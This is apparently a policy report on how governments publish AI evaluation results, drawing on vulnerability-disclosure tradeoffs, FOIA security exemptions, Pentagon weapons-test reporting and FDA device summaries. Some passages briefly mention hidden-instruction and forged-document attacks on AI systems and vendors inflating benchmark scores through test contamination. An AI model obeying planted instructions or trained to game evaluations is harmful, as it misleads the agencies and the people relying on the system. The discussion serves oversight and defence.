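An agency deciding what to publish has to compare two amounts. One is the harm it avoids because users and repairers learn of the flaw. The other is the added chance of an attack multiplied by the loss an attack would cause. Both build up for as long as the flaw stays open, and publication may shorten that time. For each option, the agency can estimate:

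Expected harm = months open × (ordinary harm per month + monthly chance of attack × loss per attack)

On security grounds, the best option is the one with the lowest expected harm.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to read documents that applicants upload. The system misreads some of them and so rejects people who qualify. A fraudster could exploit the same fault to get false claims approved. Wrongful rejections cost applicants $100,000 a month, and a successful fraud would cost $2 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each row of the table includes what the agency published in the row above.

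| What the agency publishes | Ordinary harm per month | Monthly chance of attack | Months open | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | 1% | 6 | $720,000 |
| An error rate | $60,000 | 1.5% | 5 | $450,000 |
| A category of weakness | $30,000 | 3% | 4 | $360,000 |
| A reproducible exploit | $30,000 | 25% | 3 | $1,590,000 |

When a government publishes an AI system's error rate, some applicants appeal and caseworkers check more rejections. If it also publishes the category of weakness, such as trouble with a certain type of document, caseworkers know which rejections to check. Publishing the exploit, meaning the exact steps that cause the failure, helps fraudsters without giving caseworkers anything more they can use.

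The exploit shortens the repair by a month because the vendor uses the steps to find the fault. The agency could get the same benefit by sending the steps to the vendor privately and publishing only the category. The flaw would then be open for three months with a 3% monthly chance of attack, and the expected harm would fall to $270,000, lower than any figure in the table.

Changing the assumptions can make any of the four options the best. The next table gives expected harm in thousands of dollars.

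| Assumption | Nothing | Error rate | Category | Exploit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 720 | 450 | 360 | 1,590 | Category |
| An attack costs $10 million | 1,200 | 1,050 | 1,320 | 7,590 | Error rate |
| Attackers already know the exploit, so the chance is 25% whatever the agency publishes | 3,600 | 2,800 | 2,120 | 1,590 | Exploit |
| Nobody can work around the fault or repair it in under six months | 720 | 780 | 960 | 3,600 | Nothing |

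Publishing an exploit makes sense if attackers already have it, because only defenders then learn anything new. It makes sense to withhold one if defenders can't act on the information, but an agency should be suspicious of the conclusion that they can't, since caseworkers can nearly always check more decisions by hand or stop using the system.

The result also depends on how much the category reveals to attackers. With the original numbers, publishing the category is better than publishing only the error rate if the monthly chance of attack is below about 4%. Above 7.5%, publishing the category is worse than publishing nothing.

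Real agencies will seldom know these figures, but research on software flaws gives some idea of how publication affects attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks on more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total number of attacks. Early attacks are likely to do more damage because fewer defenders have fixed the flaw by then.

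The effect was stronger in periods when people reported many flaws, possibly because security staff were busy. An agency would therefore be unwise to publish a year's worth of unfixed weaknesses on one day. The study covered ordinary software, and the effect could be larger for AI products if their flaws take longer to fix.

### Harmless facts that become dangerous together

An error rate may seem too general to help an attacker, but officials sometimes object that an attacker could combine it with other information. This is known as the mosaic argument, because small pieces that mean little separately can form a picture. The Pentagon used it in 2026 when it removed links to 25 years of weapons test reports from its public website. Adversaries, it said, could use AI to compile scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's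 *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

The argument is much older than today's AI. In 1982 the FBI's director, William Webster, wrote about a test called Operation Mosaic. He described how people could combine innocuous records released under FOIA with other records, or with what they already knew, to learn about the bureau's sources and investigations. The researcher Ryan Shapiro later requested the FBI's files on the test. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI hadn't adequately explained its claims that certain files were irrelevant or no longer existed. The court didn't rule on whether the mosaic argument was sound.

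GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) provides better evidence that combining facts can be dangerous. Investigators looked for public information about the US military and built hypothetical scenarios from what they found. In one, an attacker predicts an aircraft carrier's route from press releases, ship-tracking websites and other online activity. In another, an attacker looks for weaknesses by matching photos of military equipment with manuals for sale online. Pentagon officials called the scenarios realistic and said they had seen people target the families of deployed service members.

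This evidence supports the general idea but doesn't show that test results are a major part of the problem. GAO's scenarios concerned people, movements and equipment, and much of the information came from social media and companies that sell personal data. GAO recommended better training, coordination and security assessments, which would help even if the Pentagon published all its test scores.

AI evaluations could create a more direct risk. Suppose an agency's public inventory shows that it bought a certain product, and a contract notice gives the version. According to a test summary, that version is easy to manipulate without a particular safeguard, and the agency's privacy documents show that it doesn't use the safeguard. An attacker who reads all four documents would know that the agency's system is easy to manipulate. With AI, the attacker could search thousands of documents and quickly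 list the vulnerable agencies. The sensible response would be to delay publishing the detail about the safeguard until agencies have turned it on. The agency could still publish the error rate.

The mosaic argument becomes a problem when the people making it don't have to say what the combined facts would reveal. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but noted that people usually offer it as an argument. Any fact could become important when combined with another, so the argument could justify withholding anything. According to Just Security, the US government has increasingly used it to resist Freedom of Information Act requests since the September 11 attacks. David Pozen, in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal, accepted the basic idea but found that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove, and he wanted judges to examine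 such claims more closely.

An agency that relies on the argument should state what kind of information an attacker could combine with the results, what the attacker could then do, and why removing one or two details wouldn't be enough. If that explanation is itself sensitive, the agency could give it to an auditor in confidence. OMB's M-25-21 memo has a similar standard for software. Agencies must release their custom AI code where practicable, but they can refuse if doing so would create "an identifiable risk" to national security, public safety or the agency's own systems. The memo doesn't apply this standard to test results, but OMB could extend it.

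AI also makes it easier to check whether a summary would help attackers. Before publishing, an agency could give the draft to a few testers with good AI tools and several days. They would try to combine it with public records and to reproduce the attack from the description. If they succeed, the agency knows which detail to remove, and if they fail, it has much less reason to withhold the summary.

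Withdrawing facts that are already public achieves much less. POGO, a nonprofit that monitors the US government, found in August 2026 that many of the reports the Pentagon had unlinked were still online at their old addresses, and it posted links and copies. A foreign intelligence service could easily have saved them years ago, so the removal mostly inconvenienced ordinary readers.

### Security exemptions under FOIA

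Three FOIA exemptions deal with this kind of risk. Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy, so it doesn't cover a result just because it seems sensitive. The NSA's reported review of Grok would probably qualify, but an ordinary test by a civilian agency wouldn't.

The secrecy laws that Exemption 3 covers include one that protects intelligence sources and methods. The Supreme Court accepted a mosaic argument when it applied that law in CIA v. Sims (1985). To use the exemption, an agency has to identify a law that covers the particular record.

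Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques, as well as guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. It applies only to records from law enforcement work. The exemption might cover the conditions in which ICE's face recognition app fails, for example, but an overall error rate would be much less useful for avoiding identification. District Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the FBI could use the exemption to withhold some internal notes if people could combine them with other information to learn what it protects, but only case by case, Lawfare reported. An earlier appeals court decision, PHE v. Department of Justice (1993), requires agencies to show how a release might help people get around the law, according to the legal research service Midpage.

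These exemptions may not protect the most dangerous part of a civilian agency's report. Working instructions for manipulating a benefits chatbot probably aren't classified, may not fall under any secrecy law and aren't law enforcement records unless the agency was doing law enforcement work. Congress could fix this by exempting only the steps that reproduce a flaw, and only until the vendor repairs it.

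### Test questions that vendors can train on

Publishing test questions carries a different risk, which doesn't involve attackers. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers without getting better at the task. Researchers call this contamination. A vendor may do it deliberately to improve its scores, but it can also happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text and people copy popular test questions between websites.

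In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test problems. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in a popular public set of grade-school math problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, some by several percentage points, and the models most likely to reproduce the old problems tended to drop more. The most advanced models showed little difference. Contamination can therefore make a weaker product look as good as a stronger one to an agency comparing bids.

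Vought warned that a model can look accurate in tests and then perform worse in real use. For a benefits agency, that would mean buying a system because of its high score and discovering the real error rate from applicants' complaints. M-25-21 encourages agencies to check for this problem and make sure vendors don't train directly on the test data.

A sequestered test set lets an agency publish results without giving away the questions. The agency writes more questions than it needs and publishes a small random sample, so readers can judge whether the test is relevant and fair. It keeps the rest secret and uses them to score the products. It publishes each product's score with the number of questions, how staff wrote them and the margin of error. NIST's face recognition tests work in a similar way.

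The published sample can also help detect contamination. Before the sample is published, it should produce about the same score as the secret questions. If a later version of a product scores 95% on the sample but only 80% on the secret questions, its developer may well have trained it on the sample.

Even if the report leaves out the test questions, an agency that tests a chatbot running on the vendor's servers sends the vendor every question. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping the questions or training on them, or the agency should run the model on computers the vendor can't access. Vendors can also fit a model to the test using only the scores, by submitting repeated versions and keeping the changes that raise the result, so agencies should limit the number of attempts.

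A vendor needs to see some examples of its system's failures before it can fix them. The agency can hand over a few of the questions the system failed, stop using them and write replacements. It can publish the remaining questions when it retires the test, so that outside researchers can check the old scores for mistakes. Until then, an auditor such as GAO could read the secret questions and report publicly on whether they measure what the agency says they do.

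## How the Pentagon reports weapons test results

Since the 1980s, an independent office in the Pentagon has judged whether the major weapons it buys work when ordinary troops use them, and has reported its findings to Congress. It has also published an unclassified edition of its annual report, which anyone could read, including hostile governments. In July 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its public website.

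### Why Congress created the test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) refers to both an official and the office that official runs. Congress created the post in 1983 after several weapons failed badly. In Vietnam, soldiers and Marines died holding jammed M16 rifles. According to Responsible Statecraft, testers had found the problem, but the military rushed to issue the rifle without fixing it. The Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, had also done badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

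The Army, Navy and Air Force had been testing weapons they wanted to buy, which gave them a reason to report success. In 1986, Congress expanded the office's job to include live-fire testing, which means firing real munitions at a vehicle, ship or aircraft to see how well it protects its crew. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

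### From the test plan to the public report

The main law is section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, which GovInfo's *Title 10* reproduces. The president must choose a civilian director without regard to party and with the Senate's approval, and must give Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director can also read any test record in the department and send observers to any operational test.

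A major weapon usually goes through these steps:

1. DOT&E puts the program on its oversight list because it is expensive, gives troops an important capability or interests Congress.
2. The program's managers submit a test plan for DOT&E to approve.
3. The military service that wants the weapon runs the test, with typical users and realistic combat conditions, and pays for it from the program's budget.
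4. DOT&E analyzes the results and sends an evaluation to the Pentagon's leaders and Congress.
5. DOT&E summarizes the year's testing in an annual report, due on January 31.

Approving the plan in advance makes it harder for a service to choose easy conditions. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans in the fiscal year ending September 2025. It rejected one plan and one broader test strategy because there weren't enough resources to check the computer models they relied on.

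The law also limits the vendor's role. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a contractor's employees may not run the operational test of a weapon they worked on, and a test that uses only simulations or documents doesn't count as an operational test. Contractors who helped develop a weapon also generally can't help set the criteria for judging it, according to the text on CustomsMobile. OMB's rules for AI are looser because they let vendors run some tests.

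The Pentagon may not move a major weapon beyond small early production runs until its first operational test is complete, according to Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. But the weapon doesn't have to pass the test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has no legal power to stop a program when it finds problems, according to a CNN article on KTVZ's website. The office can only change decisions by persuading the people who read its reports, so its influence depends on who can read them.

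The director sends the annual report to the Pentagon's leaders and Congress at the same time. If the report is classified, or is unclassified but its distribution is restricted by law or policy (known as controlled unclassified information, or CUI), the director must also give Congress an unrestricted version. The heads of the military services can comment in an appendix, but they can't block a bad finding, and the director can issue the report without their comments if they miss the deadline.

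An early version of the law went further, requiring that Congress receive the director's reports on individual programs with "precisely the same content" as the Secretary's copy, according to Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. This kept Pentagon leaders from softening a report before lawmakers saw it.

The system's main weakness is that the military still runs the tests. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the testers ultimately answer to their own service, whose leaders want to field weapons quickly. DOT&E can review their work, but only if it has enough staff.

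### What an evaluation contains

In each evaluation, DOT&E first judges whether the test was adequate, then whether the weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and, where relevant, lethal. It also recommends repairs. The table shows how systems did in fiscal 2025.

| Judgment | What DOT&E asks | Yes | Partly | No | Share of "yes", fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Did the test provide enough realistic data to judge the system? | 16 | 6 | 4 | Similar to 2025 |
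| Effective | Can troops complete their missions with it? | 4 | 4 | 3 | 53% |
| Suitable | Is it reliable, available, safe and supported by good training? | 3 | 2 | 8 | 48% |
| Survivable | Can it withstand attacks, including cyberattacks? | 6 | 2 | 4 | 30% |

DOT&E evaluated too few systems in 2025 to show that weapons got worse. It found 36% of them fully effective, but if two more had been, the share would have been above the earlier average. DOT&E also evaluates different weapons each year.

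Reporting the adequacy of the test separately from the performance of the weapon helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a good result means a good weapon. A weapon may look good because the test was too easy or the testers used a different version from the one troops will get. DOT&E listed unrealistic conditions and unrepresentative versions among the problems it found in 2025. Tests of AI systems can have the same problems.

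DOT&E also reports when it can't reach a verdict. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, it lacked the data for at least one judgment, so it described the system's progress instead. Readers learn more from these descriptions than from the "In-progress" answers in the federal AI inventory, because DOT&E explains what the testers have learned so far.

The report also shows how to describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. DOT&E says that most of the systems that fell short on survivability did so because they were vulnerable to cyberattack, a finding that gives Congress a reason to pay for repairs.

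One entry in the report covers the Navy's CMV-22B, a tiltrotor aircraft that carries supplies to aircraft carriers. According to FlightGlobal, the Navy wanted it fully operational in fiscal 2026, but DOT&E planned to keep overseeing it because its fuel cell, communications equipment and gearboxes were still due to change. The existing test results might not hold after those changes. This problem arises more often with AI, because a vendor can change a model overnight.

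None of the program titles in the 2025 report names a chatbot or other AI model, although some of the weapons may contain AI. DOT&E separately completed work for Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attacks. It said that measuring the performance and risks of AI would require staff with expertise in software and data analysis. The year before, DOT&E's *Executive Summary* described a forthcoming manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon's office for testing during development, the methods are still emerging and many AI components are hard to test comprehensively. The annual report is therefore a model for publishing test results but not yet for testing AI.

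The public edition omits DOT&E's yearly assessment of missile defense, which is in a classified report, and the raw test data, which a contractor holds. The executive summary gives the year's totals without naming the systems that failed, so a reader has to search the individual entries to find them. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for Congress, told Responsible Statecraft that readers of earlier reports could see which weapons were winners and losers, but that they mostly no longer could.

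It is hard to measure how much the reports improve weapons, because there is no similar group of unreported weapons for comparison. Congress has used the reports in funding decisions, according to POGO, as cited by Defense News. Nearly half the systems that DOT&E judged from 2016 to 2024 were not fully effective, but they might have been worse without the reports.

### Earlier attempts to restrict the reports

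The Pentagon first took the reports off its website after the September 11 attacks. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favored putting the reports back because the law already allowed sensitive details to go in a classified version. While the reports were offline, the public could still get printed copies, and two watchdog groups posted material from them on their own sites. The reports later returned to the website, where DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed them in July 2026.

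During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's testing office moved to mark its reports as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which would have kept them from the public. It abandoned the effort after a backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft. At the time, the law required an unclassified version whenever the director sent Congress a classified report, as it had since 1994. But CUI is already unclassified, so an office that marked the whole report as CUI could argue that it didn't have to produce another version.

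Congress closed the gap in December 2022, according to Counsel Stack's history of the law. If the director sends Congress a classified or CUI report, the director must now also send a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". A law on AI test results should include this wording from the start, because civilian agencies can use the CUI label too.

### Staff cuts and a shorter list of programs

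On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected this to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026.

News reports give several different figures for the cuts, partly because they count different things at different times.

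| What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions (GAO) | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 |
| Programs on the oversight list (GAO) | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programs on the oversight list (POGO) | 251 | 152 in August 2025 |

The positions include administrative but not military staff. Of the original 126, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO's breakdown by unit accounts for only 89 of them, possibly because it leaves out units that the office closed.

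POGO's lower program count dates from the summer of 2025, while DOT&E counted 173 programs on September 30. DOT&E may have added programs in between, or the lists POGO compared may have left out classified ones.

Some weapons left the oversight list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop from 265 to 173. But DOT&E also decided that some programs no longer needed its oversight. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was on the August 2025 list for live-fire testing only, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. That choice is surprising, since an earlier Army rifle, the M16, is part of the reason the office exists.

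The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, some in fields they didn't know well. The Pentagon had also stopped work on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that manages its raw test data, and this disrupted access to the data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts limited how many programs the office could oversee and how thoroughly.

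According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO also warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO didn't identify any such weapon. The warning relies heavily on interviews with the office's staff, who may prefer a larger office, but the staffing figures and the interrupted access to data support it.

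In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of the about 110 efforts to buy weapons through a faster process called the middle tier of acquisition, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this oversight. Staff worried that the military services could use the faster process to avoid operational tests. An AI testing law could create a similar loophole if it applied only to large, formal purchases, because an agency can get a chatbot from a catalog for almost nothing, as it could with Grok.

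One reasonable argument for moving faster is that a weapon that arrives years late can't help anyone in the meantime. Hegseth has said he would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in using them. But Responsible Statecraft reported that independent assessments had found the office's testing doesn't cause undue delays or costs, and the Pentagon has published little to support its savings estimate.

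Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the office to do its job and restricting cuts to seven of its testing programs until September 30, 2027, according to Counsel Stack. The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

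### The removal of the reports in July 2026

On July 30, 2026, the annual reports disappeared from the menus of DOT&E's public website. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg. The reports moved to a network that requires a Common Access Card, an identity card for military staff, officials and some contractors. The Pentagon, which moved them, argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports' unclassified facts, a version of the mosaic argument.

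The public also lost its link to the oversight list. Until July, the office offered a public version, cleared in May, and a restricted version that it updated every week. By August, DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page offered only the restricted version. Without a current list, outsiders can't easily tell whether a weapon is missing from a report because nobody tested it or because the office no longer oversees it.

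The removal came soon after the Pentagon blocked another public source on weapons. In July the Pentagon told GAO that GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter was CUI, so GAO couldn't release it, even though GAO is independent of the Pentagon. A GAO official said this had not happened in two decades of F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Defense News it was "suspicious" that the Pentagon had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in spending. There is no direct evidence that officials removed the reports to hide failures. But the reports were unclassified, and the Pentagon hasn't publicly identified any fact in them that would give an adversary a dangerous advantage. It could have withheld specific details from future reports instead of removing every report since 2000.

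Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected on August 12 that section 139 requires an unrestricted version of the annual report. They are right, but the section only requires the director to submit this version to Congress, not to publish it. POGO cited another law that supports their case better, because it requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on "a publicly accessible Internet website". The Pentagon might answer that many of the files still opened at their old addresses in August, but this would contradict its claim that only people with an access card could read them.

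According to a note in the US Code, the duty to send Congress the annual report ended on December 31, 2021, under a 2016 law that ended many reporting requirements. This may give the Pentagon another argument. But lawmakers clearly believe the duty still exists. Congress removed an expiration date from section 139 itself in the last week of 2021, tightened the rules for the report a year later, and ordered the director in December 2025 to cover three more subjects in it.

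Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and answer their questions by August 26. Five days after the deadline, Defense News reported that readers still needed an access card to read them, and did not mention a reply. The next annual report is due on January 31, 2027. A Pentagon official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft didn't make clear whether the public would be able to read future reports.

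### What AI buyers can adopt

The Pentagon's terms would work well for AI with small changes. The table applies them to a system that reads applications for benefits.

| Term | Question for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Did caseworkers test the version and settings the agency will use, on realistic applications? |
| Effective | Do they make more correct decisions with it, including for applicants with unusual documents? |
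| Suitable | Can they use it every day without too many outages or too much extra checking? |
| Survivable | Does it resist forged documents and hidden instructions? |

If every agency used these terms, a buyer could compare their reports and see which questions nobody had tested. The verdicts would still need numbers, because "partly effective" could describe a system that fails 2% of applicants or one that fails everyone who applies in Spanish.

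Someone independent of the purchase should write the report. GSA tests AI models and negotiates the deals under which agencies buy them, so it has some of the same conflict of interest that the military services had before 1983. An agency could assign the report to its inspector general or to a testing office that reports directly to the agency's head. The writer would need access to all the test records, including those the vendor's staff produced. The vendor should be able to reply to the report but not delay its publication.

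The independent director reportedly ordered the removal of the weapons reports, so independence alone doesn't guarantee disclosure. A law on AI evaluations should therefore require that reports be published on a public website by a set deadline and stay online. It should also specify who can withhold a detail and for what reason. If the agency that bought the system can mark an auditor's whole report as restricted, it can block publication even though the auditor is outside the agency, as the Pentagon did with GAO's F-35 report.

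### What does not carry over

An annual report suits weapons that take many years to develop, but it's too slow for most AI. The fiscal 2025 report covers tests from October 2024 onward and is dated March 2026, so some of its findings were about 17 months old when it came out. In that time, an agency's chatbot may have switched to a different model.

There are also far more AI systems than major weapons. DOT&E published 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, while federal agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI that year. An office working at DOT&E's pace would need about 16 years to evaluate each use once. Some would take much less work to evaluate than an aircraft, and many agencies use the same products, but one central office still couldn't test everything. It could test the most widely used products itself and check a sample of the agencies' own evaluations.

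Weapons test reports can also help foreign militaries, which may be able to exploit a missile's weakness for years because replacing missiles is slow and expensive. Few foreign governments would gain as much from learning how often a benefits system misreads pay slips. Civilian agencies therefore usually have a weaker security argument for withholding error rates than the Pentagon, which published its verdicts on weapons for decades. That argument is stronger for AI on military networks, where a foreign intelligence service might be able to plant a document that makes a chatbot reveal secrets. Even there, the Pentagon could publish that a system isn't yet survivable and keep the method of attack in a classified report.

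## How the FDA publishes its reviews of medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and it has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of most of its reviews. Each summary covers one product and normally comes out soon after the decision, so readers don't have to wait for an annual report like the Pentagon's. But the device makers write most of the summaries, and many leave out how accurate the device is or who took part in the tests.

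The FDA has also published letters refusing to approve drugs. Their publication shows what happens when a government agency starts releasing negative results about named companies.

### Three routes to market

The manufacturer runs the studies of a device, and the FDA reviews the results but rarely tests the device itself. What the public can read depends on which of three review routes the device takes.

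| Document | Devices it covers | Who writes it | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) summary | Those similar to a device already on the market | The manufacturer | Within 30 days of FDA's clearance | Anything the manufacturer considers confidential, so FDA has little to redact |
| De Novo decision summary | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | FDA | After FDA grants the request | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
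| Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data | High-risk devices | The manufacturer drafts it and FDA edits it | With the approval | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information |

Nearly all AI devices go through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called the predicate. The 510(k) summary must describe the device and its intended use and compare it with the predicate. It has to cover clinical results only if the manufacturer relied on them to show equivalence. A reader may therefore learn that a new device is about as good as its predicate without learning how good the predicate was.

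A manufacturer can also skip the 510(k) summary by promising to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. FDA doesn't post a summary when a device fails a 510(k) review, so a hospital that looks up a cleared product can't find out whether FDA turned down an earlier version of it.

Even so, *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) points out that these documents are among the few regulatory texts that hospitals, patient advocates and researchers can routinely read.

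### The summary for an AI eye test

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, is a program that checks photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in April 2018. It was the first AI device that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

The decision summary starts with a narrow intended use. The program detects "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it, and it works with one model of camera.

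The main study enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course, so the study was close to an operational test. Specialists at a separate reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers treated their grades as the correct answers. Of the 900 people, 819 had both a specialist grade and a result from the program.

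| | Specialists found the disease | Specialists did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Program did not flag the patient | 25 | 556 |

The program detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, or 87%. The 95% confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in who took part, is about 82% to 92%. The program correctly gave a negative result for 90% of the people without the disease, with an interval of about 87% to 92%. The first interval is wider because fewer people in the study had the disease than did not.

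The summary also covers the program's limits. Clinics shouldn't use the program on patients who are pregnant, who have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment or surgery on the eye. It doesn't look for other eye diseases, so a patient with a clear result could still have glaucoma.

The accuracy figures exclude 33 of the 852 people whom the specialists had graded. The program couldn't produce a result for them, usually because of the image quality, and a clinic would have to photograph such patients again or send them to a specialist.

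A clinic could use this summary to check whether its patients and camera match those in the study and to estimate how many referrals to expect. It would not need the program's code or the study's images, which the FDA did not publish. A benefits agency could write a similar summary for a document-reading system, including the share of documents the system failed to read at all.

### What other AI device summaries leave out

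IDx-DR was a new kind of device, and the FDA wrote its summary. Researchers who reviewed the whole collection, mostly 510(k) summaries, found much less information in the typical document than in the IDx-DR summary.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Six researchers recorded whether each summary gave the study design, measures of accuracy such as sensitivity (the share of sick people a test catches), and patient outcomes. Only 24% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and three reported patient outcomes.

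*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024. A little over half had a clinical performance study in their published documents. Fewer than a third of those studies gave separate results for men and women. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites an earlier review of 692 devices, which found that 1.9% of the summaries linked to a peer-reviewed publication.

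| Missing from the summary | Share of devices | Devices examined |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity of the people studied | 96.4% | 692 |
| Any demographic information | 95.5% | 691 |
| Detailed performance results | 53.9% | 692 |
| Size of the training data | 53.3% | 691 |
| Study design | 46.7% | 691 |
| A clinical performance study | 44.1% | 903 |

In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, researchers gave each of 1,012 devices up to 17 points for what its public summary disclosed about the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. After the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, the average rose by 0.88 points. The improvement was real but small, and other things may have contributed to it, such as growing interest in AI among journals and hospitals.

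The four studies mostly draw on the same documents, so they don't confirm each other as separate samples would. Their findings also depend on what counted as a result, since some of the devices sharpen images or measure organs, and sensitivity means little for those. The demographic figures are the hardest to explain away, because nearly every medical AI device works on data from people, and a manufacturer could say in one line who they were.

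When a public summary omits test results, the testing may still have been done. FDA reviewers see the manufacturer's full submission, which isn't public and may contain the missing results. Empty fields in the federal AI inventory are ambiguous in the same way. In the study of 903 devices, though, the documents for about a quarter explicitly stated that no clinical performance study had been done.

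Longer summaries wouldn't necessarily help readers judge whether a device is fair. Lui and Wang suggest that a summary can contain a lot of technical and procedural detail but little that is useful for that judgment. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

The public records are incomplete, but they let outsiders do research that would otherwise be impossible. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the AI devices on FDA's list with later reports of problems in another FDA database. Nobody could do this for the AI that federal agencies buy, because there is no public list of incidents and the inventory doesn't give product versions.

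### The proposed model card

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a partial remedy in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which suggests that manufacturers put a model card in the public summary. A model card briefly describes an AI model in a standard format, covering what the model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performed and where it is likely to fail. The draft ends with 14 pages containing a sample card and a sample 510(k) summary that includes one. The law firm Faegre Drinker expected manufacturers to find these pages particularly welcome.

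The document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance to publish "as resources permit". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began that month, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI. A final version is therefore likely but not certain, since the FDA dropped four of the documents on its priority list in fiscal 2025.

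Even the final version will only be a recommendation, so a manufacturer could leave out the card or include one that describes the test population as "diverse" and gives no numbers. The performance field in the UK's algorithm records has a similar weakness. A card would still make missing information easier to notice, since a reader could find the empty line without searching a 10-page document.

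### Letters refusing to approve drugs

When the FDA can't approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists what is wrong and often explains how to fix it. For decades the FDA kept most of these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, and companies decided what to tell the public.

Companies told the public very little about why FDA had rejected their drugs. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, the releases reflected only 93 of the 687 reasons FDA had given, or about 14%. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports further figures, apparently from the same research. FDA called for a new clinical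 trial in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in press releases for only 59% of them. In seven letters FDA cited higher death rates among patients who received the drug, and one company disclosed this.

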